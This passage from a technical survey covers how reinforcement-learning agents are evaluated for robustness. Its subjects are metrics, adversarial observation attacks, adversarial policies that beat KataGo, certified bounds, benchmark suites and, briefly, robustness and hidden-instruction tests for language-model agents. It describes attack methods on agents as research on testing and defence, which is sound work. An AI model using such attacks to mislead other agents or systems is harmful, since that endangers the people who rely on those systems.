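Pullum treats stability as a property of the learning algorithm and robustness as a property of the trained agent. An algorithm is stable if a small change in the training data produces a similar agent. Many authors don't keep to this distinction, and several papers in the review use the two words interchangeably. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) uses "stability" differently, to mean how little a robot agent's behaviour changes when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning.

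Resilience concerns recovery, though the wider literature often treats it as another word for robustness. Only three of the 248 papers in Pullum's review were about it. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) measure the two separately for agents that manage congestion in electricity grids. They disturb the agent's inputs but not the simulated grid, then measure the loss of reward and the recovery from it. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires robustness and resilience in high-risk sectors but gives no detailed method for assessing either.

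Suppose a sensor fault cuts one agent's hourly reward from 100 to 40, but it recovers to 95 within three hours. Another agent's reward drops only to 75 but stays there. The second agent is more robust at the moment of the fault, and the first is more resilient. The first also collects more reward over a long enough period, but an evaluator who measured only the initial drop would miss this.

### The common metrics

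The worst-case return is the lowest value among the conditions in a stated set:

W(π) = min over P of J(π; P)

It ignores how likely each condition is, so one extreme and improbable environment can determine the result.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the bad outcomes instead of taking only the worst:

CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ VaR_α(X) ]

Here X is the return and VaR_α(X) is its α-quantile, the value that a fraction α of outcomes fall at or below. Suppose a policy earns 100 in 18 of 20 episodes, 40 in one and 0 in another. Its mean return is 92, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average of the two worst episodes, 20. The interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is 0, so the policy would look perfectly consistent by that measure. Chan and colleagues therefore report measures of both the spread of results and the lower tail.

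Researchers also apply CVaR to drawdown, which is how far an agent's score has fallen from its previous best. If an agent in training scores 80, 75, 70 and 65 in successive tests, no drop between tests exceeds 5, but the drawdown reaches 15. Such a gradual decline matters to a bank whose agent keeps learning after deployment.

The fraction of nominal return retained compares a policy with its own performance before the shift:

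F(π; P) = J(π; P) / J(π; P₀)

where P₀ is the nominal environment. In one test by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a robot policy retained 0.95 of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 0.33 under the heaviest image blur. The ratio needs a meaningful zero. If a policy's return falls from 100 to 50, it retains half. Adding a fixed bonus of 100 to every episode changes nothing about its behaviour, but the returns become 200 and 150, and it now retains three quarters. With negative returns, the ratio can be meaningless.

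The area under the curve combines results at different shift sizes. If ε is the size of the shift and ε_max the largest one tested, dividing the area by ε_max gives an average return:

A(π) = (1/ε_max) × ∫ J(π; ε) dε, for ε from 0 to ε_max

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) includes this area in its software alongside CVaR and the drop in return. The area takes into account every size tested, but it depends on the largest size the evaluator tests and on the units chosen for ε.

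### One set of results, three winners

In this invented example, an evaluator tests three agents without a shift, with a mild one and with a severe one.

| Agent | No shift | Mild | Severe | Mean | Worst case | Fraction retained, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 | 0.20 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 0.67 |
| C | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 0.82 |

A has the highest mean, B has the best worst case, and C retains the largest fraction of its nominal return. Any of the three could therefore be correctly ranked first from the same nine numbers, depending on which measure a paper reports.

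C's win is the least useful, because B earns more than C in all three conditions. C retains most of its return partly because that return was lower to begin with. The fraction of return retained can help locate a weakness, as in the robot test, but choosing between agents also requires comparing their actual returns.

The choice between A and B depends on how often severe shifts occur. The mean in the table weights the three conditions equally. If no shift and a mild shift are equally common, A has the higher average as long as severe shifts make up less than about 43 per cent of cases. An operator who can tolerate an occasional return of 20 should then prefer A, but if a return of 20 means a crashed vehicle, the average is the wrong basis for the choice.

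Even the area under the curve can favour either agent, depending on the sizes assigned to the shifts. If the mild shift has size 1 and the severe one size 2, and straight lines join the points, A averages 75 and B averages 66. If the severe shift has size 10 instead, most of the curve lies between the mild and severe results, and B averages 61 to A's 59.

A claim that one agent is more robust than another is therefore incomplete without the shifts tested and the metric used. Pullum's review includes a decision tree based on a similar idea. The user chooses the property, the application field and the changes the agent must withstand before seeing a list of metrics.

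### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The worst case in the table was easy to find because there were only three conditions. An adversary who can alter every observation slightly has far too many options for an evaluator to try them all. Let J(π, ν) be the return of policy π against adversary ν. Then for any adversary ν₁ that the evaluator tries,

min over ν of J(π, ν) ≤ J(π, ν₁)

If the strongest attack tested reduces an agent's return to 80, its worst-case return is at most 80 but could be 10. A weak attack therefore makes the agent look more robust than it is. The same applies to physical shifts, since the worst of ten tested friction levels may not be the worst of all possible levels.

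Zhang and colleagues found a much stronger attack by training the adversary. At each step, the adversary sees the true state and chooses a false observation within a fixed distance of it. The agent acts on the false observation, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. While the agent's policy stays fixed, the agent and its environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process for the adversary, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary without access to the agent's internal workings.

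In a small enough problem, a program can solve this process exactly to find the true worst case. Zhang and colleagues did so in a grid world where the adversary could shift the agent's apparent position by one square. The agent used no neural network and had learned the best route perfectly, but the adversary could make it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembered past observations avoided almost all of the damage. For larger problems, a neural network has to learn the attack, so the result is again only an upper bound.

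Each entry in the table is an average return over 50 episodes on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Both agents use PPO, but the defended one also learned to keep its actions similar when its observations change slightly.

| Attack on observations | Ordinary agent | Defended agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Critic-based attack | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| Attack that changes actions most | 1,759 | 4,662 |
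| Strongest earlier attack | 268 | 3,412 |
| Learned adversary | −872 | 2,511 |

The ordinary agent still scores higher in the third row, so an evaluator who stopped there would conclude that the defence was useless. Stronger attacks reverse that ranking, but they also show that the defence is weaker than it first appeared. The learned adversary lowered the defended agent's score by 900 points more than the strongest earlier attack did. It made the ordinary agent's robot walk in the wrong direction.

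Zhang and colleagues then trained agents and adversaries in alternation. This method, combined with the earlier defence and a network that remembers past observations, raised the Ant agent's return under the strongest of the six attacks to 3,765. They tried hundreds of adversaries on each agent, which makes the figure more credible, but the worst-case return could still be lower.

*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) describes a later attack that first works out which action would hurt the agent most and then looks for an observation that causes it. This made learned attacks practical for agents that see images, such as those that play Atari games. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can compute the best attack efficiently in a known environment, while finding the best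 defence is NP-hard in general. They also identified many special cases where a good defence is easier to compute.

A defence can also succeed because the evaluator allowed only certain kinds of attack. Most attacks on image-based agents change each pixel by a small amount, which rarely alters what the picture shows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to produce realistic false views, such as a crossing without its pedestrians. These views cut rewards by more than half in various environments, including for agents with the most advanced defences. A claim of robustness to small pixel changes can still be true, but it covers only some of the ways a camera image can mislead an agent.

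### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, an adversary can attack an agent by playing against it, without access to the agent's observations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a leading Go program. They won more than 97 per cent of games against a version playing at a superhuman level. The adversaries did not play Go well, but won by drawing KataGo into serious blunders. In the main attack, known as the cyclic attack, KataGo misjudges the safety of a ring-shaped group of its own stones and loses all of it. Human experts learned to use the same method to beat superhuman programs.

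KataGo's average performance did not reveal this weakness, because its usual opponents don't play that way. Testing it against thousands of strong human players would have shown that it was almost unbeatable, which would have been correct for those opponents.

Go looked like a good place to repair such a weakness because the programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can make only legal moves, and even a novice can learn to defend against the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

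The first defence was already part of KataGo's own training. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions typical of the attack. One of the resulting networks never lost to the original adversary. But the researchers then trained that adversary further against the defended network, using 8 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defence, and the adversary's win rate rose to 92 per cent.

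The second defence consisted of nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and the program then learned to resist it. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier adversaries. The table shows how newer adversaries performed against both defences. A program plays better when it searches more positions before each move, and KataGo needs about 64 search steps to reach a superhuman level.

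| Defended program | New adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Most of the other adversaries found variations on the cyclic attack that people can barely tell apart from the original, but the defended programs failed to counter them.

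The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes images differently. Cyclic attacks beat that program too, so the old network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and so rarely meets unusual strategies.

The defences seem to have helped, since the attackers' win rates at high search levels are well below the original 97 per cent. But testing each defence only against the attack it was built to stop would have been misleading, because the estimated worst case would have been a near-perfect record for the defended agent.

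Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring how much compute it takes to train a winning adversary. This suits Go, where the worst-case return is uninformative because some opponent can probably always win. The separately trained adversary in the last row used less than 5 per cent of the defended program's training compute. At a lower search level, it learned to win faster than the original adversary had learned to beat an undefended KataGo. But this measure is also an upper bound, because somebody may find an attack that needs less compute.

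### Certified lower bounds

Certification calculates a return that no adversary within stated limits can push the agent below, rather than testing the agent against particular attacks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes several methods. CARRL tracks the range of values a network could produce if the true observation lay anywhere within a certain distance of the observed one, then picks the action with the best guaranteed value. CROP can certify that a change below a certain size will not alter the agent's choice in a given state. It can also certify the return of a whole episode, as can a later method, ReCePS, which Li and colleagues extend.

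Many of these methods rely on smoothing, which adds random noise to every observation before the agent sees it. An adversary can then only move the centre of the noise. If the move is small compared with the noise, the agent receives nearly the same range of observations as before, so its average return can't change much. For noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a move of size ε, the probability of any outcome changes by at most

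2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose returns always lie between 0 and 100, and the smoothed agent averages 80 over 10,000 episodes without an attack. If the adversary's move is half the standard deviation of the noise, the formula gives 0.197, so the average can fall by at most 19.7. Subtracting this and a further 1.6 for sampling error from 80 leaves a certified return of 58.7, at 99 per cent confidence. If the strongest known attack reduces the return to 70, the true worst case lies between 58.7 and 70.

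Li and colleagues replace this simple subtraction with an optimisation that uses the full distribution of returns. They also certify a risk-averse measure that penalises variable returns. Their guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- It applies to the agent with noise added, which may perform worse than the original agent.
- The adversary has a fixed budget for the whole episode, and the calculation assumes that it alters only the first observation.
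- The environment itself follows its usual rules.
- The bound holds with 99 per cent confidence instead of certainty, because it comes from sampled episodes.

The fixed budget is a severe limit for long tasks. An earlier proof for Euclidean distance justifies treating the adversary as if it used the whole budget at the start. Measured this way, altering each of 1,000 observations by only 5 per cent of the noise's standard deviation uses a total budget of 1.58 standard deviations. The certified return in the example would then drop from 58.7 to about 21. More noise would raise the guarantee against the same attack but would also make the agent's task harder.

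Li and colleagues tested their method on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a simplified problem of when to replace a machine. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified returns than ordinary agents, especially when the adversary had a large budget, but too much caution lowered the certified returns again. These tasks are small compared with driving from camera images. A guarantee for small numerical changes also would not cover a missing pedestrian or the Go adversaries, which win through legal moves without altering the program's view of the board.

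## Robustness benchmarks and why none is agreed

Between 2020 and October 2026, researchers released at least five software suites for testing how well agents cope with shifts. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RRLS* that the field still had no standard benchmark for robustness, and offered their own. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the same point in *Robust Gymnasium*. Mohan and colleagues said the same about tests against attacks when they released RoAd-RL in June 2026. Chen and colleagues released RobustRLlib that October.

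| Suite | What changes | Tasks | When the agent meets the change | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite | Delays, unreliable observations, safety limits and other practical difficulties | Four control tasks | In training | Average return late in training |
| RRLS | Mass, friction and outside forces | Six simulated robot tasks | In training and testing | Worst and average return over a grid of conditions |
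| Robust-Gymnasium | Observations, rewards, actions and the environment | Over 60 tasks from eleven collections | The user chooses | Usually return in the deployment environment |
| RoAd-RL | Observations | Lunar landing and highway driving | In testing | Area under the return curve, relative to the unattacked agent |
| RobustRLlib | Observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, timing, appearance and goals | Mainly walking, manipulation, navigation and driving | Mostly in testing | Normalised return |

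How well an agent copes with a change depends heavily on whether it trained with that change. A bank whose data always arrive a month late can train its agent with that delay, but it can't train on a recession that nobody foresees. An agent could do well when tested on one kind of change and badly on the other. When Gu and colleagues added noise to a simulated running robot's observations or actions, performance fell fastest if the agent had trained without the noise.

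### The suites from 2020 to 2025

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine difficulties that they thought kept reinforcement learning out of practical use, including scarce data, delays, safety limits and rewards that combine several goals. They built test environments for eight of the nine, leaving out the need for policies that operators can understand. The tasks are swinging up a pole on a cart and making three simulated robots walk.

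The researchers trained two leading algorithms on each task with five seeds and usually reported the average return over the last 100 training episodes. They had no separate test phase because a real system often has none. To study scarce data, they instead measured how much return an agent loses before its performance settles. Suppose the best algorithm eventually earns 100 per episode, and another agent earns 40, 60 and 90 before settling. That agent has lost 60 + 40 + 10 = 110, or 1.1 episodes' worth of the best return. The researchers also combined several difficulties in one environment, and both algorithms failed quickly even when each difficulty was mild.

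RRLS covers a narrower problem in more detail. Its tasks run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and an evaluator varies up to three physical properties at once. For one running robot, ground friction ranges from 0.25 to 10 times its normal value. The software divides each range into equal steps and tests the agent at every combination, so ten values for each of three properties would give 1,000 environments. The evaluator reports the worst and average returns.

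Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five of the tasks, with ten seeds each. TD3 is a standard algorithm that trains only under normal conditions. Domain randomisation picks random conditions for each training episode. The other three train against an adversary, which sets the physical properties (M2TD3), pushes the robot (RARL) or interferes with its actions (NR-MDP). The scores are scaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

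| Method | Worst condition | Average over conditions |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 scores highest in the worst condition and domain randomisation scores highest on average, so each method leads on the measure it optimises. RARL beats the standard algorithm on one measure and loses to it on the other. Even within a single suite, which method ranks first depends on the metric. Many of the differences are also uncertain. For example, M2TD3's worst-case score on the humanoid stand-up task is reported as 1.0 ± 3.32.

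Gu and colleagues, by contrast, made their suite as broad as they could. A user picks a task, such as opening a door with a robot arm, and chooses what to disturb and how often. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack, or a change to the robot's body or surroundings. One of the attackers is a language model that receives a description of the task and the current state and reward, then returns a false state for the agent to act on. This attack reduced the return of a four-legged robot trained with PPO more than uniform random noise did.

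The paper compares small groups of algorithms on selected tasks and gives no overall ranking. Some of the results are hard to generalise from. For example, one safety-focused algorithm did better with disturbances during training than without them.

### Defences that did more harm than the attacks

RoAd-RL tests only how well an agent copes with false observations and whether a filter placed in front of it helps. Mohan and colleagues trained six agents, using three algorithms on each of two tasks. They tested each agent under every combination of four attack settings (three attacks and no attack) and eight defence settings (seven defences and no defence), which gives 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. For each configuration they ran 600 episodes across five attack sizes, including zero.

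A score of 1 means the agent did as well on average as it does with no attack and no defence. The table shows some results for DQN and SAC, another standard algorithm. The single-step attack changes the observation once, in the direction that most disturbs the agent's choice, and the ten-step attack repeats this in smaller steps.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging recent observations | Rounding | Clipping outliers | Attack detector |
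|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar landing, DQN, single-step | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| Lunar landing, SAC, ten-step | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, ten-step | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

In lunar landing, the attack detector did far more damage than any attack. It replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it accepted, so a falling lander may act on an old reading of its height. On the highway, the attacks had almost no effect on the SAC agent, but the detector cut the agent's score by more than four fifths.

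The paper's summary describes averaging as consistently strong, which fits the lunar landing results better than the highway ones. Averaging recovered part of the loss in the hardest lunar landing case but nearly halved the SAC agent's score on the highway, so an engineer who chose this defence based on the lunar landing results would have made the driving agent much worse.

Some of the high scores don't indicate robustness. The PPO agent in lunar landing scored 1.428 under the ten-step attack, according to Mohan and colleagues because it was poorly trained and small disturbances happened to help it. On the highway, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 reported combinations of attack and defence. An agent whose actions hardly depended on its observations would get the same result.

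The attacks are also fairly weak tests of the defences, because the attack software receives the agent's policy but not the defence, so it can't search for observations that get past the filter. The scores therefore measure how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. There was also only one trained agent for each algorithm and task, six in all, so the results may not hold for other agents trained with the same three algorithms.

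### How far robust methods lead standard ones

The largest comparison so far uses RobustRLlib, a library of 17 algorithms designed for robustness and six standard ones. Chen and colleagues tested them under 273 configurations of shifts. Their main comparison covers 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones under 220 configurations, with five training seeds each. Some of the algorithms learn by interacting with a simulator and others learn from fixed records.

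They convert returns to a common scale, on which 0 and 100 stand for fixed reference returns. For a one-legged hopping robot, a random policy's return of −20 scores 0 and an expert's return of 3,234 scores 100, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. They also sort the shifts into four levels of severity. The hopping robot's gravity is 10 per cent higher or lower than normal at the mildest level and 40 per cent at the most severe.

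The robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 points at the most severe, and both groups' scores fell as severity increased. Designing for robustness therefore helped at every level, but it helped least at the most severe level, where an operator would need it most.

Domain randomisation's lead in the mildest test may come partly from its training, which varied gravity and the hopping robot's body shape and motor strength by up to 10 per cent, the same range as that test. Two other robust methods, which train against an adversary that falsifies observations, had about 5 million training steps, while the standard PPO agent had 2 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original study of those methods had used the same numbers of steps.

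The severity levels are also partly a matter of choice. For a robot arm that reaches towards a target, the third level cuts motor strength to a tenth of normal and the fourth doubles it. Doubling is the larger change in absolute terms (100% of normal strength, against 90%), but the task might well be easier with strong motors than with very weak ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether methods do best against the shifts they were designed for, and found that this was partly true. On the hopping robot, domain randomisation, which targets changed dynamics, performed best among the methods that learn in a simulator when the dynamics changed, but also when actions arrived late. The method that performed best under false observations was designed for them, but it also performed best under disturbed actions. Among the methods that learn from records, the best method depended on the kind of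 shift. A method's stated target therefore gives some indication of its strengths but doesn't reliably predict them.

The results were worst when several shifts happened together. The team took combinations of shifts from published work on real robots and applied them to the hopping robot and to an arm that pushes an object. The strongest method of each type scored less than half its normal score. A delay of only one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds, was enough by itself to cut the hopping robot's score by about two thirds. Moving the goal cut the arm's score by about a quarter. Some of the ranges were extreme, with parts of the arm weighing between 0.03 and 32 times their normal mass, so the result doesn't show that the methods would fail under every realistic combination.

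A high return under shifts can also hide unsafe behaviour. When a robot arm had to open a drawer in changed conditions, two methods each succeeded about 99.6 per cent of the time. The method trained with a safety constraint kept the strain on the arm's joints within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes, while the method trained without one exceeded the limit in every episode.

### Why image classifiers have a common benchmark

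Researchers who study image classifiers have had a widely used robustness benchmark since 2020. *RobustBench* (2020) ranks more than 120 models on a public leaderboard, and its software gives access to over 80 of them. The main score is robust accuracy:

(1/N) × Σ min over |δ| ≤ ε of 1[f(x + δ) = y]

Here x is one of N test images, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. The change to the image, δ, can be no larger than ε. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the classifier still gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. ε is usually 8/255, so an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

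The benchmark uses AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, to find harmful changes. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and at least one attack succeeds on 30 of those 90, its robust accuracy is at most 60 per cent. The benchmark's developers invite other researchers to try to lower these accuracy figures with attacks adapted to a particular defence.

Agreement was easier in image classification because the problem is simpler. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the correct answer stays the same. An agent's correct actions are not fixed in this way. A robot with a heavier leg may need to walk differently, and an early mistake changes the situations it faces later. All the classifiers in a category also take the same images as input, so anyone can download a trained model and test it, whereas an agent trained to land a spacecraft can't be tested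 on driving. *RobustBench* narrowed the problem further by starting with image classification alone and restricting which models it accepted.

Researchers can agree on a test and still disagree about whether it measures the danger they care about. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the image changes of 8/255 used in RobustBench are unrealistically large. Simple detectors found almost all of the altered images, so such attacks would seldom succeed in practice. The attacks also became less effective at higher image resolutions. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it, so these results don't show that the classifiers are safe.

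### The argument for a single standard

The case for adopting one robustness benchmark for reinforcement learning rests on three premises:

1. Researchers can compare methods only if they test them on the same shifts.
2. A shared set of shifts can cover the changes that matter in practice.
3. A method that ranks high on the shared set will also rank high on other tasks and under other shifts.

Good evidence supports comparing agents under the same shifts. Zouitine and colleagues tested RARL and NR-MDP agents, each against the adversary it had trained with. On the running robot, NR-MDP had an average return of about 10,990 and RARL had −74. But the two adversaries could do different things, so these returns aren't directly comparable. When both agents faced the same grid of conditions, RARL had the better worst-case score.

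To compare methods fairly, researchers have to use identical shifts and also agree on the metric, as the RRLS results show, on how much training each method gets, and on whether it may train under the test conditions.

It is much less clear that one set of shifts can cover what matters. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of an agent's interaction into five parts that can change:

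- the states in which episodes start
- what the agent observes
- how the system turns the policy into actions
- how the environment responds
- how it produces rewards

A change can occur between training and deployment, during operation, or both. The five parts can change in 31 possible combinations, and the three kinds of timing bring the total to 93 types of shift, not counting differences in size or task. None of the studies in the mapping covered all five parts.

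The existing suites also leave out whole areas of application. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues discuss healthcare and recommendation systems as motivating examples, but their four tasks are all simulated control problems. Most of the tasks in the later suites involve robots or vehicles. Results from such tests, such as performance under altered gravity, don't show how a bank's lending agent would perform in a recession.

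A shared set of test conditions could still cover one field well. Many kinds of robots face worn motors, delayed signals and poor lighting, and engineers can measure the size of these problems on real machines. Chen and colleagues measured a delay of 83 milliseconds on one two-armed robot and included shorter and longer delays in their test. A standard for robot arms is therefore more plausible than one for reinforcement learning as a whole.

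The claim that rankings carry over is the weakest of the three. In RoAd-RL, averaging observations was the most reliable defence in the lunar landing task and one of the more harmful in the highway task. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on the task, the kind of shift and how they produced the shift. Wibowo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from published benchmarks and their own experiments, in which they changed a small grid world while DQN, PPO and A2C agents were learning. No method did best under every kind of change.

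Some broader results do generalize. Robust methods beat standard ones on average at all four levels in RobustRLlib, and M2TD3 had the best worst-case score on four of five tasks in RRLS. The evidence is consistent with using a standard benchmark to check whether a general approach helps, but not with using it to pick the best method for a new task. A benchmark's builders could test this by ranking methods on half of their tasks and measuring how well that ranking predicts the ranking on the other half.

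### Letting users choose their own shifts

The larger suites address the problem of coverage differently. Gu and colleagues made their suite modular so that users can assemble a test that resembles their own situation. For example, an engineer who expects faulty sensors can test for those and ignore wind. In RobustRLlib, a short specification records what each test changes, by how much, how often, and with which seed, so another laboratory can repeat the test exactly.

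This makes a test more relevant to its user but loses some of the comparability that a standard should provide. Two papers can use the same suite without sharing a single test. Researchers can also choose the shifts that favour their method. As with comparisons across many Atari games, testing under many shifts will produce some statistically significant differences by chance, and a paper could report only those.

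A modular suite with a fixed default set would avoid much of this. RRLS already has a default grid for each of its ranges of physical properties, and RobustRLlib's main comparison uses a fixed grid of 220 conditions, 110 for each of its two types of learning. If papers reported results on such a set as well as on the shifts their authors chose, readers could compare methods on the shared set and use the other results to judge relevance. Wibowo and colleagues add that any claim of robustness should state which parts changed and when, since an agent that performs well under one shift may not do so under another.

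Their own proposal also measures recovery, which a test of frozen policies can't detect. They combine performance before and after the change with the time and extent of recovery in a single score, and report the immediate loss separately. All five suites in the table mainly measure returns under the shift, so making any of them the standard would leave recovery largely unmeasured.

### What official standards require

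Regulators and standards bodies have not agreed on a robustness benchmark. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after deployment to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, a problem that reinforcement learning agents can have. The article directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it contains no specific robustness test for such agents.

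The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Its 2021 overview describes statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods, and a second part from 2023 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. These methods can apply to the network inside an agent, but they don't provide a shared set of tasks and shifts for comparing agents. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later work.

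### Robustness tests for language-model agents

Similar problems arise in evaluating language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks that test whether such agents behave safely. None focused primarily on robustness, and seven covered it secondarily. The reviewers used robustness to mean, for example, that an agent behaves the same way when a user rewords a request, and that one early error doesn't spread through a long plan.

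The reviewers also ran 12 language models on four of the benchmarks and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. They used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. Grok 4.20 ranked least safe on a test of harmful requests and safest on a test of instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

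This disagreement partly results from what the reviewers compared. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on another. On one benchmark, 10 of the 12 models scored exactly zero, so those 10 can't be ranked against each other. The disagreement is good evidence against treating any of these scores as a measure of general safety, but it doesn't show that two tests of the same risk would disagree.

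Researchers have since published tests aimed at robustness itself, though they mostly measure whether an agent completes its task and not whether it stays safe. *AgentPerturb* (2026), from October, tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks. Each model attempted every task once in its original form and again in 12 altered versions, and the score is the percentage of performance lost:

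100 × (C − P) / C

where C is the score on the original tasks and P is the score on the altered ones. A fall from 64 to 48 is therefore a loss of 25 per cent. The average loss was 21.8 per cent on one benchmark and 26.4 per cent on the other. Two models both scored 64.0 on the original tasks of one benchmark, but one of them lost almost three times as much as the other when the tasks changed. The ranking also depended on the benchmark, since the model that lost least on one was only in the middle on the other. With 25 tasks in each, some of that movement could be chance.

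Another new benchmark, RobustBench-TC, tests how agents choose and call software tools. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) adapts 13 types of change from it and applies them to 2,501 requests. In six of the 13 types, the agent chooses between two tools that do the same job, but the more expensive or slower one has the familiar name. An agent that relies on the name instead of reading the description will pick the worse tool.

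These tests differ less in their formulas than in the changes they apply. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three measures of robustness, for tool failures, altered environments and reworded instructions. Each divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, giving the share of accuracy kept. *AgentPerturb* uses the same calculation but reports the share lost. The three listed measures are also capped at 1, so an agent that improves after a change scores the same as one whose accuracy stays level. As with robots, an agent with low accuracy can still score high on these measures if the change reduces that accuracy only slightly.

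Li and colleagues recommend that the field agree on a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks, run them in a modular framework, and report confidence intervals and results from repeated runs. They also want at least five rewordings of each test case and plans that involve at least five tool calls. Because the rankings in *AgentPerturb* changed so much between two benchmarks, such a set would be more informative if researchers reported each benchmark's results separately instead of averaging them into one score.

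## What fairness means for an agent that decides repeatedly

An agent can earn a high return even when one group of applicants receives most of its refusals. Fairness criteria are meant to reveal this, but researchers designed many of them for one-off predictions, and they can behave differently when an agent's decisions change the people it will judge next.

### Criteria for one round of decisions

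In this invented example, 1,000 people apply for a loan. Group A has 900 applicants, 720 with a score of 7 and 180 with a score of 4. Group B has 100 applicants, 40 with a score of 7 and 60 with a score of 4. In both groups, the probability of repayment is 0.9 at a score of 7 and 0.4 at a score of 4. The bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8, so it earns most by approving only applicants with a score of 7.

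Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(a = 1 | A) = P(a = 1 | B)

Here the rates are 80 and 40 per cent, a disparity of 40 percentage points.

Equality of opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

P(a = 1 | y = 1, A) = P(a = 1 | y = 1, B)

Each side is a true positive rate. On average, 720 people in group A would repay, and the bank approves 648 of them, or 90 per cent. In group B, it approves 36 of the 60 who would repay, or 60 per cent. This criterion is hard to compute in practice because a real bank doesn't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

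The table shows what the bank does if it maximises profit under each criterion.

| Constraint | Approval rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 40% | 90%, 60% | 76 |
| Statistical parity | 80%, 80% | 90%, 87% | 60 |
| Equality of opportunity | 80%, 85% | 90%, 90% | 58 |

The bank could also equalise the rates by rejecting more of group A, but that group is so large that this would cost more.

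Under both constraints, the bank approves many people in group B with a score of 4 and nobody in group A with the same score. This conflicts with individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment:

|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here π(x) is the probability of approving applicant x, d measures how different two applicants are, and L is a constant. If only the score counts as a difference, applicants with equal scores must have equal chances of approval. Let q₇ and q₄ be the approval probabilities at the two scores. The groups' approval rates then differ by 0.4 × (q₇ − q₄), so statistical parity holds only if the score does not affect approval. Approving everyone would lose 20, so the bank can satisfy both criteria without a loss only by lending to nobody. Equality of opportunity and individual fairness conflict in the same way. The conflict depends on the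 choice of d, and someone who thinks the scores understate group B's reliability would choose a different d.

### Criteria based on long-run value

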